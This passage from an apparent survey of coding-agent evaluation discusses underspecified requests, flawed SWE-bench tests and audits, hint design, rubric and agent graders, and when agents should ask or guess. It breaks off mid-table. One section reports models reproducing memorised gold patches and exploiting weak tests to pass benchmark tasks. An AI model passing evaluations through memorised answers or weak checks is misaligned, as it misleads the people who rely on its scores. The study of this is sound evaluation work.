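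*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two newer OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, along with GLM-5.3 and two DeepSeek models. Its 48 tasks involve using tools, for example to set directory permissions or transcribe audio, and most are not repository issues. Each task has one complete version and six incomplete ones, in which the goal, the context or the constraints are ambiguous or missing. The team ran every model in four scaffolds, for 20,160 runs in total.

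The agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs when they had complete information, 25.0% when the goal was ambiguous, and 12.5% when the goal was missing. The two GPT-5.6 models ranked first and second out of five on the complete tasks, but fourth and fifth on the incomplete ones.

These drops are much larger than in RealSWE, but the test was much harsher. The tasks included tools that lead to the wrong result or break a rule, and each run had a five-minute limit. When the constraints were missing, agents finished the work but scored zero in 77.5% of runs, because the evaluation enforced rules they hadn't been told.

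Agents that stopped to ask a question got no answer, which could have penalised the more careful models. Huang and colleagues checked this by replacing each run that contained a question with the same system's average result on the complete task. The average ranking of the models stayed the same, so unanswered questions don't explain why the GPT-5.6 models fell behind. However, the study used 48 tasks of a different kind from repository issues, so it can't establish that the same thing would happen with those.

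AM-Bench and LHAW found opposite effects when they compared missing details with vague ones. In AM-Bench, missing information lowered success more than ambiguous information in all three categories. In LHAW, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded on 29.6% of attempts at a set of office tasks when Pu and colleagues deleted details, and 19.2% when they replaced them with vague phrases. They suggest that a phrase like "the file" encourages a confident wrong guess, while a gap is easier to notice. The AM-Bench result is better supported because the LHAW comparison used only one model, but the answer may depend on the task.

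For repository work, the best evidence on newer models comes from issues in their original wording. *SWE-RPG* (Zhou, Chong and colleagues, 2026) collected 163 tasks whose original requests average 301 words but still leave out an average of 4.5 details that a correct fix depends on. One issue is about a program that strips spaces when it imports tab-separated files. It doesn't mention that the handling of comma-separated files must not change, although the two formats share code.

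Six models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Kimi K3, resolved an average of 31.5% of these tasks across three scaffolds. GPT-5.6 Sol then compared each failed run with a list of the unstated details and a plan for the fix. It attributed failure to a missed or misunderstood requirement in 24.5% to 46.0% of all runs, depending on the model and scaffold. This was the most common cause of failure in most model and scaffold combinations.

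Newer models evidently still miss requirements that a request leaves unstated. But Zhou and colleagues didn't run the same tasks with the details filled in, so we can't tell from their figures how many more the models would have resolved. Their method also tends to overstate the share of failures due to misunderstood requirements, because the judge attributed each failure to the earliest step that went wrong, and understanding the requirements comes before planning and coding.

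## Why can't a benchmark simply use vague requests?

A vague request has many correct results, and fixed hidden tests accept only some of them. If a benchmark replaced its task statements with messages like "The export looks off", some agents would fail because they misunderstood the developer, and others because they made a reasonable choice that the tests reject. The score would not distinguish between these failures. Adding detail to the request makes the grading fairer, but then the agent no longer has to work out what the developer wants.

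### How a correct fix can fail

The New York test for the date-export bug calls `export_row`, a function that already exists, so an agent doesn't have to guess its name. Suppose instead that the maintainer had fixed the bug by moving the time zone conversion into a new function and testing that function directly:

```python
from billing.dates import local_due_date

def test_local_due_date():
    # midnight on 14 July in New York is 04:00 UTC
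    due = utc(2026, 7, 14, 4, 0)
    assert local_due_date(due, "America/New_York") == "2026-07-14"
```

An agent that deletes the duplicate conversion fixes the export. But the test stops with an import error and the patch scores zero, because the patch has no function called `local_due_date`. Even the long bug report wouldn't have helped, since it doesn't mention that name either.

The benchmark's designers could add a sentence to the task statement:

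> Put the conversion in a new function `local_due_date(due, timezone)` in `billing/dates.py`.

The agent can now pass, but the sentence also reveals that the fault involves due dates and time zones. An agent given only "The export looks off" would have had to discover that.

OpenAI found a hidden naming requirement like this in SWE-bench Verified. The task is to make a diagram tool display Python's type hints, but the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the human fix introduced and the issue never mentions. Tests can also require an unstated value. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) describes a Django task about a date field that crashes when someone enters an enormous year. The test accepts only the result "0-0-0". A fix that returns whatever the user typed, as the field already does for other invalid dates, stops the crash but fails the test.

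Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) added lists of requirements and notes on function names to *SWE-Bench Pro* to prevent such failures. When they tested two models without these additions, GPT-5's resolve rate fell from 25.9% to 8.4% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%.

Deng and colleagues blame tests that reject valid alternatives. That is plausible, but the resolve rates alone can't show how many of the extra failures were correct patches rather than misunderstandings. The drop was much smaller in RealSWE, where agents kept the notes on function names.

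### OpenAI's two audits

OpenAI has audited both benchmarks. In February 2026 it examined 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, chosen because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from July 2026, covers the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 of these as suspicious, and they then went through two separate reviews. In the first, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final judgment. In the second, five engineers reviewed each task.

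| | Verified (February) | Pro (July) |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the set | 500 | 731 |
| Tasks reviewed closely | 138 | 286 |
| Tasks judged flawed | about 82 | 200 (agents and researcher), 249 (engineers) |
| Share of the reviewed tasks | at least 59.4% | 69.9%, 87.1% |
| Share of the whole set | at least 16.4% | 27.4%, 34.1% |

The 59.4% figure applies to hard tasks, not to Verified as a whole. The 16.4% is a minimum because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 tasks. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) similarly objects that a sample chosen for failure can show how tests go wrong, but not how often.

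For Pro, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken, and it withdrew its recommendation to use the benchmark. It sorts the faults into four main types:

- Overly strict tests enforce details of the implementation that the task statement doesn't specify, such as the name `local_due_date`.
- Underspecified prompts leave out a requirement that the tests enforce and that an agent couldn't reasonably infer.
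- Low-coverage tests check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass.
- Misleading prompts point the agent towards the wrong behaviour. In one task about tables of contents, the examples in the prompt start with one space and the tests require two.

In the February audit, 35.5% of the 138 tasks had overly strict tests, and 18.8% had tests for functionality that the description didn't mention. Another 5.1% had other problems.

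Agents can pass a broken task, because low-coverage tests raise scores, while the other faults tend to lower them. The best models had reached 80.3% on Pro by July. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, whether through weak tests, good guesses or memory.

The second problem in the February audit was that models had memorized some tasks. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about Verified tasks for up to 15 turns each. All three could reproduce the gold patch or exact details of the task statement for some tasks.

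Hidden requirements make this worse, because a model that has memorized the original fix can supply the required name. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve fairly. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue doesn't specify. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added a parameter with that name around version 4.1.

Aggarwal and Hu estimated how common overly strict tests are across the full benchmarks. They gave two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, each task statement and its tests, and asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. They flagged a task when both models answered no. This method caught 89% of the tasks that earlier human audits had identified as too strict, and it wrongly flagged 4% of a set of fair tasks.

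It flagged 23% of Verified tasks and 35% of public Pro tasks. The Pro figure is less certain because Aggarwal and Hu had no set of Pro tasks known to be fair to check against. On Verified, the 30 best public submissions resolved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others.

### How little can a hint give away?

If tests depend on names that an agent can't know, the smallest fix is to disclose only those names. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) compares ways of doing this. Designers have to choose which names to disclose and how much to reveal about each one. The paper calls these choices selection and projection.

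Its selection rule, DefUse, compares the code that the human fix added with the tests that came with it. It discloses a new name only if one side defines it and the other side uses it:

DefUse = (def(*C*) ∩ use(*T*)) ∪ (def(*T*) ∩ use(*C*))

Here *C* is the new code, *T* is the new test code, def means the names that a piece of code defines, and use means the names it refers to. In the date-export example, the fix defines `local_due_date` and the test calls it, so DefUse discloses it. If the fix also added a helper that only `local_due_date` calls, that helper would not be disclosed, because an agent can pass without it. The second half of the formula covers cases such as a test that creates an input with a new field that the agent's code has to read.

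The projection rule is called Declaration. It reveals what a programmer could read from the line that declares the function, along with its location:

- its name and kind (function, class, variable or file)
- the file it belongs in, and whether that file is new
- for a function, its signature, meaning the inputs it takes

The Declaration hint doesn't describe what the function does. For an Ansible task about detecting a computer's language settings, it gives the function's name (`get_best_parsable_locale`), its file and its two inputs. A fuller hint in the style of SWE-bench Pro also includes the shell command to run, the settings to prefer and the error to raise. The fuller hint is 13 times as long and reveals much of the solution.

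The main comparison used 131 SWE-bench Pro tasks, always with Declaration hints, and varied only which names the agent received. DefUse disclosed an average of 1.2 names per task, while an automated imitation of Pro's own approach disclosed 17.2. The table shows how many tasks each model resolved.

| Model | No names | DefUse | Pro-style selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 77 | 91 | 95 |
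| MiniMax M2.5 | 8 | 20 | 29 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 11 | 17 | 29 |

For GPT 5.6 Luna, the short hints worked almost as well as the long ones. The two weaker models gained much more from the extra names, but it isn't clear whether those names explained the requirements or gave away parts of the design.

Each model attempted each task only once per condition, so the small differences mean little. In a separate run on the same tasks with no names, GPT 5.6 Luna resolved 85 instead of 77, a change twice as large as the gap between DefUse and the Pro-style selection. The 16 extra names per task made no clear difference to this model, but the experiment is too small to show that they had no effect.

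DefUse also covers only names, so it would not help with the Django task that requires "0-0-0" or the table of contents that needs two spaces. It suits detailed issues better than vague requests, because someone who has read the bug report learns little from the name `local_due_date`, while someone who knows only that the export looks off learns a lot from it.

### Repairing the task statements

Some benchmark designers write the missing behaviour into the task statement. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) did this for SWE-Bench Pro. Its rule is that the statement must mention any behaviour that the human fix adds and a hidden test checks, but not how the fix achieves it.

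In one task, agents had to write a scanner that lists the applications installed on a Mac. They reported an application as "Sample.app", as the instructions implied, but the test required "Sample". The team repaired the task by adding an instruction to remove the ending. It found unstated requirements in 141 tasks and repaired 119 of them. It dropped the other 22 because their tests checked how the original fix was written, and stating that requirement would have given away the solution.

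The full clean-up repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, or about 66%. That is well above OpenAI's 30%, but 247 of the 480 had problems with the grading software or the environment. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours reviewing suspected faults. To check their corrections, a second engineer had to solve the task from the new text alone, without having seen the original task or the human fix.

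The best system now resolves 99.4% of the remaining 642 tasks. Newer models and better grading software account for some of that, but the added sentences clearly mattered. Every agent the team tried on the old version had failed the same 18 of the 27 tasks with repaired statements, and the leading systems now all solve 15 of those. The leading agents can evidently carry out a clear specification of this size almost every time. The repairs made the benchmark fairer, but it no longer measures how well agents work without a clear specification.

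### Changing the tests instead

A benchmark can keep the request short if its tests accept more solutions. In UserSWE, for example, Wu and colleagues let a judge model adapt a test to the function name an agent chose, provided the adapted test still fails on the old code. *Longtail-SWE* (2026) describes a task whose tests required text to be converted to one storage format, although the task statement did not include this requirement. After the team removed it, three patches that had failed passed unchanged.

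Aggarwal and Hu tried this on a larger scale, using Claude Opus 5.5 to loosen the tests of the flagged Verified tasks. Each loosened test had to fail on the unfixed code and pass on both the gold patch and the agents' patches that had passed before. They then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed only the fail-to-pass tests, and 61% passed.

Some of those patches are probably wrong, because loosening any test lets more patches through. To measure this, Aggarwal and Hu had the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the patches that had failed on those tasks then passed. Most of these patches came from five tasks. In four of the five, the patches they inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one that the original test had covered.

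If every newly passing patch counted, each of the 30 leading submissions would gain 33 to 60 of the 500 tasks, and 28 would change rank. Aggarwal and Hu call these gains an upper bound.

Adding tests to catch wrong patches risks rejecting correct ones. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* reports that the team behind SWE-ABS, which strengthens the tests in Verified, had to revise or remove its new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks because they were tied to particular behaviour of the gold patch.

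Benchmark builders can check their tests by running them on a solution written without access to them. In *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026), an agent attempts each task this way, and a reviewing model then compares the test result with its own judgment of the work. If a correct solution fails or an incorrect one passes, the tests go back for repair. This can quickly reveal a name that the tests require but that isn't in the request. However, one attempt covers only one of the many ways to read a vague request.

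### Rubrics and agents as graders

A grader can also judge a patch without fixed tests. Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026), in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, have an agent read the repository before the change and write a rubric, which is a list of yes-or-no criteria with weights from 1 to 3. A second model reads the patch and marks each criterion. The score is the weighted share that the patch satisfies:

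*S* = Σ *w*<sub>i</sub>*s*<sub>i</sub> / Σ *w*<sub>i</sub>

Here *w*<sub>i</sub> is the weight of criterion *i*, and *s*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the patch meets it and 0 if not. A rubric for the date-export bug might give 3 points for exporting the same date as the invoice page, 2 for leaving Berlin invoices correct and 1 for avoiding unrelated changes. A patch that corrects the date on New York invoices, breaks it on Berlin invoices and changes nothing else would meet the first and last criteria and score 4/6, or 0.67, regardless of the function's name.

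Writing a rubric cost a median of 25 cents, and grading a patch cost half a cent. On 400 Verified tasks, a passing patch scored higher than a failing one for the same task about 83% of the time. The scores are reliable enough to compare agents over many tasks, but not to decide whether a single patch is correct.

Some of the disagreement comes from faulty tests, which make the rubrics look worse than they are. But some criteria are wrong, and the grader misses faults that only appear when the code runs. It also gives passing patches higher scores when they resemble the human fix. The agent wrote its rubrics from full issue reports, so the result doesn't show that it could write a fair rubric for a vague request like "The export looks off".

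Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Trace2Eval*, apply rubrics to 129 real requests that people had sent to coding agents. They rebuilt the starting files and software for each request and had judge agents score the results on 11 qualities, using the source code and the running program. At first the judges' scores differed too much from those of human annotators. After several rounds of changes to the judges' instructions, the judges agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, but only on some qualities. The reference scores came from annotators, who had to infer what the original users wanted.

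Agents can also test a program the way a user would. In *SWEeper-Bench* (2026), the coding agent gets a buggy web application and an open-ended prompt. A second agent checks the result in a browser, which avoids hidden function names. The checking agents passed the human fix in 99.8% of cases and the buggy version in less than 1%, at an average cost of $0.16 to $3.84, depending on the model.

Those are the two easiest cases to tell apart, so the figures don't show how well the checkers handle partial or unusual fixes. The checks also look for one particular bug, so an agent that followed the open-ended prompt and fixed a different real bug would fail.

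### Human judges

Experienced developers can recognise a good solution that nobody anticipated, so METR (2026) had project maintainers review patches from SWE-bench Verified. But human review is expensive because people have to start again with every new model, whereas automatic tests are reusable and quick to run (METR, 2025).

For *SWE-Cycle* (2026), three full-time annotators checked an AI judge's verdicts on 946 pieces of agent work, averaging one an hour. At that rate, grading ten models on 500 tasks would take 5,000 hours. People also miss problems. Engineers screened every task in Verified for unfair tests, but Aggarwal and Hu's judges later flagged 23% of the tasks.

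Human judges also need to know what the developer wanted. A reviewer who has read only "The export looks off" can tell whether a patch is tidy and whether it breaks anything, but not whether it fixed what was bothering the developer. Someone has to write down the developer's intention in advance or be available to answer questions about it.

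## Should an agent ask or guess?

An agent should ask about a missing detail when answering would take the developer less time than a wrong guess would waste on average. Agents seldom ask in recorded sessions, but that isn't a fault in itself, because many guesses are safe.

### The rule

Let *q* be the human time that a question takes, *g* the chance that the agent's best guess is right, and *c* the human time that a wrong guess costs. Guessing then costs (1 − *g*) × *c* on average, so asking pays when

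*q* < (1 − *g*) × *c*

Suppose the agent fixing the date export isn't sure whether due dates should follow the customer's time zone or the company's. Assume for illustration that the developer needs 3 minutes to read and answer the agent's question. If the agent guesses wrong instead, the developer spends 25 minutes noticing the wrong dates, explaining the problem and reviewing a second patch.

If the agent's guess has a 90% chance of being right, guessing loses 0.1 × 25 = 2.5 minutes on average. Asking takes 3 minutes, so the agent should guess. At 80%, guessing loses 5 minutes on average, so the agent should ask. The break-even point is 88%.

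The severity of a mistake can matter more than its likelihood. If the agent were about to rewrite the stored due date of every invoice, and a mistake took ten hours to undo, it should ask even when 98% sure, because the expected loss from guessing is 12 minutes (0.02 × 600 minutes).

The rule assumes that the answer guarantees a correct result. When it might not, (1 − *g*) should be replaced by the amount by which the answer raises the chance of a correct result.

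In *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, Suri, Mathur and colleagues use a related expected-value calculation for agents that call software tools. They separate uncertainty about what the user wants from uncertainty in the model's own predictions. Asking the developer mainly helps with the first. An agent that doesn't know how Python handles time zones, for example, should read the documentation instead.

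*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a simpler method, in which the agent rates from 0 to 1 how much the request leaves open and must ask if the rating reaches a set threshold. A rating of 0.5 only means that the user probably has an unstated preference about at least one choice, so the rating isn't the probability of a wrong guess. If it were, the threshold in the date example would be 3/25, or 0.12. A single threshold also can't suit both minor and serious mistakes.

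### Noticing, asking and using the answer

An agent can't apply the rule to a gap it hasn't noticed. It also has to ask a question whose answer matters, and then use the answer. Take the request "Fix the due dates in the CSV export. They're wrong for US accounts." The agent first has to notice that the request doesn't specify the right date. It could then ask "Should the export show the same date as the invoice page?", which would determine the fix. Asking "Which file contains the export code?" would waste the developer's time, because the agent can search for the file. If the developer answers yes to the first question, the patch still has to make the export match the invoice page.

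*ClarEval* (2026) illustrates good and bad questions with a user who asks for code to "organize" a list. GPT-5 Coder asked whether that meant sorting and, if so, in which order. Qwen2.5-Coder asked about the structure of the items and how to handle the ID, and only asked about the sorting order on its third turn. CodeLlama-70B sorted the list by ID in ascending order without asking a question.

### Benchmarks that forbid questions or make them free

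If a benchmark forbids questions, every agent has to guess. An agent that would have asked gets the same score as one that never noticed the gap, if both guess right. If a benchmark doesn't penalize questions, *q* is zero and asking is better than guessing whenever the agent is less than certain. The best strategy is then to ask about everything, which no developer would put up with.

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, made unnecessary questions count against the agent. Human annotators took detailed tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and a database benchmark and put three to five "blockers" in each, meaning details that are missing, ambiguous or contradictory. The agent can put questions to a simulated human, who reveals a detail only if the question is about one of the blockers. The scoring combines precision, the share of questions that were relevant,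 with recall, the share of blockers that the agent resolved:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that resolves four of five blockers by asking 50 questions, only four of them relevant, has a recall of 80% and a precision of 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

The table covers the 150 software tasks. The first two result columns give the share of tasks that a model solved at least once in three attempts.

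| Model | All details given | Had to ask | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% |

The collapse exaggerates how poorly the agents resolve blockers, because an agent must resolve every blocker to pass a task. An agent with an independent 35% chance of resolving each of four blockers would resolve all four only 1.5% of the time. Even so, these models missed about two-thirds or more of the blockers.

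HiL-Bench mostly measures whether an agent notices that information is missing. Trinh and colleagues rejected any blocker that an agent could resolve by guessing or searching, so *g* is close to zero and asking is always right. In real use, an agent also has to recognise when a guess is good enough. Ask-F1 doesn't test that, and it treats all questions as equally burdensome and all missing details as equally important.

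### Ambig-SWE: how much do answers help?

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, tested noticing, asking and using answers separately. They had GPT-4o shorten the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified until, by design, an agent would understand the general problem but not be able to solve it. Each model then worked under three conditions:

- In the full condition, it received the original issue and could not ask questions.
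- In the hidden condition, it received the shortened issue and could not ask questions.
- In the interaction condition, it received the shortened issue and could question a simulated user who had the original.

Every model did significantly better with interaction than without it, but significantly worse than when given the full issue. The largest relative gain was 74%, which an earlier version of the paper, *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), attributes to Claude Haiku 3.5. Haiku reached about 80% of its full-issue performance with interaction, so it must have reached a little under half without it.

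But the interaction prompt told the agents that details were missing and that they had to ask. To test whether agents would notice missing details without being told, the team gave them either version of an issue, made questions optional, and recorded whether they asked within the first three turns. The team tried three prompts that encouraged questions to different degrees. The table shows each model's results with the prompt that made it most accurate.

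| Model | Performance with answers, relative to the full issue | Asked about a full issue | Didn't ask about a shortened issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 89% | 3% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | about 80% | 24% | 9% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | about 80% | 6% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 59% | 30% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54% | 93% | 6% |

Haiku used answers well but rarely asked for them unless it had to. Llama asked about nearly everything. Qwen 3 Coder, which matched Claude Sonnet 4 on ordinary SWE-bench tasks, never asked under any of the three prompts. Prompt wording also had erratic effects, and DeepSeek-v2 asked less often the more the prompt encouraged questions.

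Qwen also had trouble using the answers it received. When the simulated user told it which files to change, it often searched the code for them anyway. It resolved 52% of the tasks where it had been given file locations and 55% of the others.

These results are for models from 2024 and 2025. The setup probably makes questions look more valuable than they usually are, because real vague issues contain more code and error messages than the shortened ones. The simulated user was also cooperative and knew which files needed editing, which someone reporting a bug often doesn't know.

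### "Ask or Assume?": a separate agent that looks for gaps

In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) tried to improve how well agents notice missing information by giving that job to a second agent. The first agent explores the repository and edits the code, while the second reads the record of that work and decides whether the request is missing something. They compared this scaffold with a single agent that did both jobs, again on shortened issues from SWE-bench Verified.

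With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the two-agent scaffold resolved 69.4% of tasks, compared with 61.2% for the single agent and 54.8% without questions. Daniel Vaughan's *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026) reports from the paper's June revision that the two-agent scaffold asked about 68.8% of the tasks, averaging 3.06 questions on each. It resolved 76.9% of the tasks it didn't ask about, almost the same as the 77.6% resolved without the option to ask, so it was mostly right not to ask about them.

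These figures imply that the resolve rate rose from about 44% to 66% on the tasks where the agent did ask. With the invented times from the date example, three questions take the developer about 9 minutes to answer. A 22-point higher chance of success saves only 0.22 × 25 minutes, or 5.5 minutes, so asking would take more time than it saved. Asking would save time overall if a failed patch wasted more than about 40 minutes, or if the developer could answer each question in less than about 1.8 minutes.

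The calculation is rough, because the second agent may have helped in other ways besides prompting questions. But it shows that an agent can raise its resolve rate by asking and still waste the developer's time. Kimi K2.6 reached the same 69.4% resolve rate in the same scaffold, but it asked questions about 87% of the tasks and averaged 8.71 questions, so a developer would have to answer more than three times as many.

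The timing of questions differed too. When the prompt required questions, 97.6% of them came early in the task. The two-agent scaffold with Claude asked 41.8% of its questions early and 43.4% in the middle, while the single agent asked 43.9% of its questions late. A late question can still prevent a wrong patch, but by then the agent may have built a lot of code on the wrong assumption.

*CONTRA* (2026) argues that this approach still misses necessary questions because it leaves the decision to the model. CONTRA instead looks for questions whose answers would change what the code does. In a test with GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a limit of five questions per task, it chose better questions than "Ask or Assume?" and two other methods. So models released well after those in Ambig-SWE still struggle to ask the right questions.

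### Dialogue-SWEBench: starting from a chat message

In Dialogue-SWEBench, King and Flanigan cut each of the 500 Verified issues down to an opening chat message that leaves out the key details. A simulated user knows the full issue but can't see the code, the tests or the human fix. A second step checks each of the simulated user's replies for invented facts and for claims to have run code. Human reviewers found no faults in the simulated user's behaviour in 97.5% of 120 conversations.

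King and Flanigan compared a standard scaffold, the interactive scaffold from Ambig-SWE and one of their own. Theirs tells the agent to keep a list of the details it needs, such as the expected behaviour, and to mark each one "unknown" until it finds out. They also ran their scaffold on 50 tasks with a user who never replied.

| Model | Standard | Interactive | With a list of details | Points lost when the user never replied |
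|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 34.3% | 54.2% | 58.8% | 28 |
| GPT-5 | 47.5% | 54.6% | 58.0% | 14 |
| Devstral 2 Small | 26.8% | 42.2% | 38.6% | 10 |
| Qwen 3 Coder (30B) | 23.2% | 25.4% | 32.3% | 12 |

The losses in the last column are the best evidence that the answers themselves mattered, since everything else stayed the same. They are imprecise, though, because each of the 50 tasks is worth two percentage points.

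Questions also saved some computing. Agents averaged 61 steps per task in the standard scaffold and 51 in the one with the list, and the average cost fell from 48 to 38 cents. With the list, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini resolved about the same share of tasks, but GPT-5 averaged 11.9 conversation turns and GPT-5-mini 8.4.

For one fix that should take under 15 minutes, GPT-5-mini asked two useful questions, while GPT-5 sent a long list of which the user answered only two. GPT-5 never followed up on its question about improper inputs, and it wrote code that ignored them when it should have raised an error. Asking too many questions can therefore leave the one that matters unanswered.

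### The case against frequent questions

When an agent asks a question, a developer who has moved on to other work has to stop, remember what the agent was doing and perhaps read some code before replying. Meanwhile, the agent may sit idle. The same question is less disruptive ten seconds after the request, when the developer is still looking at the screen, than forty minutes later.

Developers may welcome questions. *Curiosity by Design* (2025) compared ordinary coding assistants with one that asked about vague requests before answering, and participants in its user studies strongly preferred the one that asked. But that assistant was built to answer queries, so the result may not apply to an agent that interrupts someone during a long task.

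An agent can find many answers in the repository. In Ambig-SWE, Claude Sonnet 4 explored the code first and asked an average of 4.03 questions per task. Qwen 3 Coder asked 6.02, some about details it could have looked up, and obtained only slightly more information. The desired behaviour is a better subject for a question because it is harder to find in the code and, when a request omits it, is the detail that helps agents most.

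Exploring also helps an agent discover what to ask. On the database tasks in HiL-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the blockers when it could inspect the database, and 11% when it had only the task description. An agent required to ask all its questions before starting would therefore miss many of the useful ones.

A quick draft can sometimes replace a question. *Asuka-Bench*, a benchmark for building websites, is based on the premise that many requirements become clear only when users see an intermediate result. In one *Dialogue-SWEBench* example, a user wanted a function to accept either nothing or a set (a collection without duplicates). The agent proposed converting other collections to sets, and the user replied that the function should raise an error instead. Another agent's questions had failed to uncover this requirement.

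For the date export, the agent could make its best guess and show the developer three invoices with their old and new dates. The developer could spot a wrong date in a few seconds, so *c* might fall from 25 minutes to five. Guessing would then be better than asking a three-minute question whenever the guess has more than a 40% chance of being right. This only works if the draft is quick to check and easy to discard. A 400-line patch is slow to check and hard to discard, and an agent that has already overwritten the stored invoices can't offer the change as a draft.

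## Do rankings hold when the agent works with a user over several turns?

The models that do best on single-turn tasks mostly stay near the top when a user corrects them over several turns. Their exact order often changes, but most gaps between the leading models are small enough that they could be due to chance. Shortening the requests in RealSWE also changed the order little, with six of seven models keeping their relative positions.

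Testing an agent in longer conversations requires someone to play the developer. People are expensive and never repeat a conversation exactly, so most benchmarks use a simulated user, a language model that plays the developer.

### How a simulated user is built

For the date-export bug, a designer might give the simulated user the long bug report and tell it to open with "The export looks off." If the agent asks which dates are wrong, the user answers. If the agent fixes the column headings instead, the user replies that New York invoices are still dated a day early.

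The benchmark's designer has to decide what the simulated user knows, when it reveals each fact, how it speaks and what grades the code. Three recent benchmarks differ in these choices.

| | *SWE-INTERACT* | *SWE-Together* | UserSWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 75, from three existing benchmarks | 109, rebuilt from 11,260 recorded sessions | 72, from existing benchmarks and project histories |
| What the user knows | The full task statement, plus the agent's code, which it can inspect | What the original developer wanted, plus a summary of the agent's latest work | A fixed set of facts about the symptom and its possible causes |
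| When it reveals it | One requirement at a time, after looking at each version of the code | When the agent's work meets a condition taken from the original session | After each turn, depending on the agent's reply and the test results |
| How it speaks | Always as a terse, exacting senior developer | Like the developer in the recorded session | In one of eight styles, which can change every turn |
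| What grades the code | The original tests and rubrics, at the end | A judge model with a fixed rubric, at the end | Tests, after every turn |

A simulated user that follows a fixed script treats every agent the same, but it may complain about a fault the agent never introduced. One that improvises responds sensibly but may help some agents more than others. All three designs compromise by keeping the facts the same for every agent and having a model write the wording.

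### SWE-INTERACT: the same tasks with and without a user

*SWE-INTERACT* offers the most direct comparison because its agents attempted the same tasks with a full task statement and with a simulated user who opened with a vague request, then added requirements while reviewing the code. The simulated user's manner imitates that of the expert nitpickers in SWE-chat. The table gives resolve rates, with the changes in percentage points.

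| Model | Full statement | With a simulated user | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 26.7% | −24.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.0% | 24.7% | −23.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% | −12.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 14.7% | −10.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 18.8% | −2.5 |

The two leaders stayed in front, although their scores roughly halved. Sonnet 4.6 rose from last place to third, but that change is uncertain because the 95% confidence interval for its score with a user (about 13% to 26%) includes the scores of both models it overtook.

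The agents usually learned what the user wanted. By the end of a session, the code from GPT-5.5 and the two Claude models addressed over 90% of the task's goals on average, according to a model that compared the code with a checklist, but many of these solutions still failed the tests.

GPT-5.5 labelled the causes of 287 failed runs. Coding errors and forgotten requirements each made up about a third of the labels, and misunderstandings about 14%. In another 12%, the simulated user had never mentioned something the tests required. For example, one user asked for a function that takes a web address and a list of allowed sites. The agent wrote it, but the tests also called the function without the list. Failures like that don't measure the agent's ability, so the true effect of working with a user is somewhat smaller than the table shows.

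The scores in the table average two runs, each with a different model playing the user. When Claude Opus 4.7 played the user, GPT-5.5 led Opus 4.8 by 25.3% to 22.7%. When GPT-5.5 played the user, Opus 4.8 led by 30.7% to 24.0%. These gaps are only two and five tasks out of 75, so the reversal may be due to chance, but it could also be due to the change in which model played the user.

Four of the five models scored 2.7 to 6.7 points higher with a more forthcoming user, who explained the requirements when asked. With that user, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 tied at 29.3%.

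### SWE-Together: do stronger agents need fewer corrections?

*SWE-Together* rebuilds real sessions instead of converting existing tasks. Its designers looked for sessions in which they could restore the repository, identify what the developer wanted and check the outcome. Fewer than 1% of the recorded sessions were included, so the benchmark leaves out most open-ended work.

After each agent turn, the simulated user decides whether to speak. By default it stays silent and lets the agent continue. The benchmark then counts how much correction each agent needed:

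User Correction = corrections + 0.2 × nudges

In a correction, the user says that something is wrong, such as "Still wrong for New York." In a nudge, the user only hints at it, such as "Are you sure that works for every time zone?" Two corrections and one nudge give a score of 2.2. New requests and ordinary questions don't count, so this measure is narrower than pushback in SWE-chat.

Seven models attempted every task twice in the same scaffold. A run succeeded if the judge model gave it at least 0.85 out of 1 on the task's rubric.

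| Model | Successful runs | User Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63% | 1.38 |
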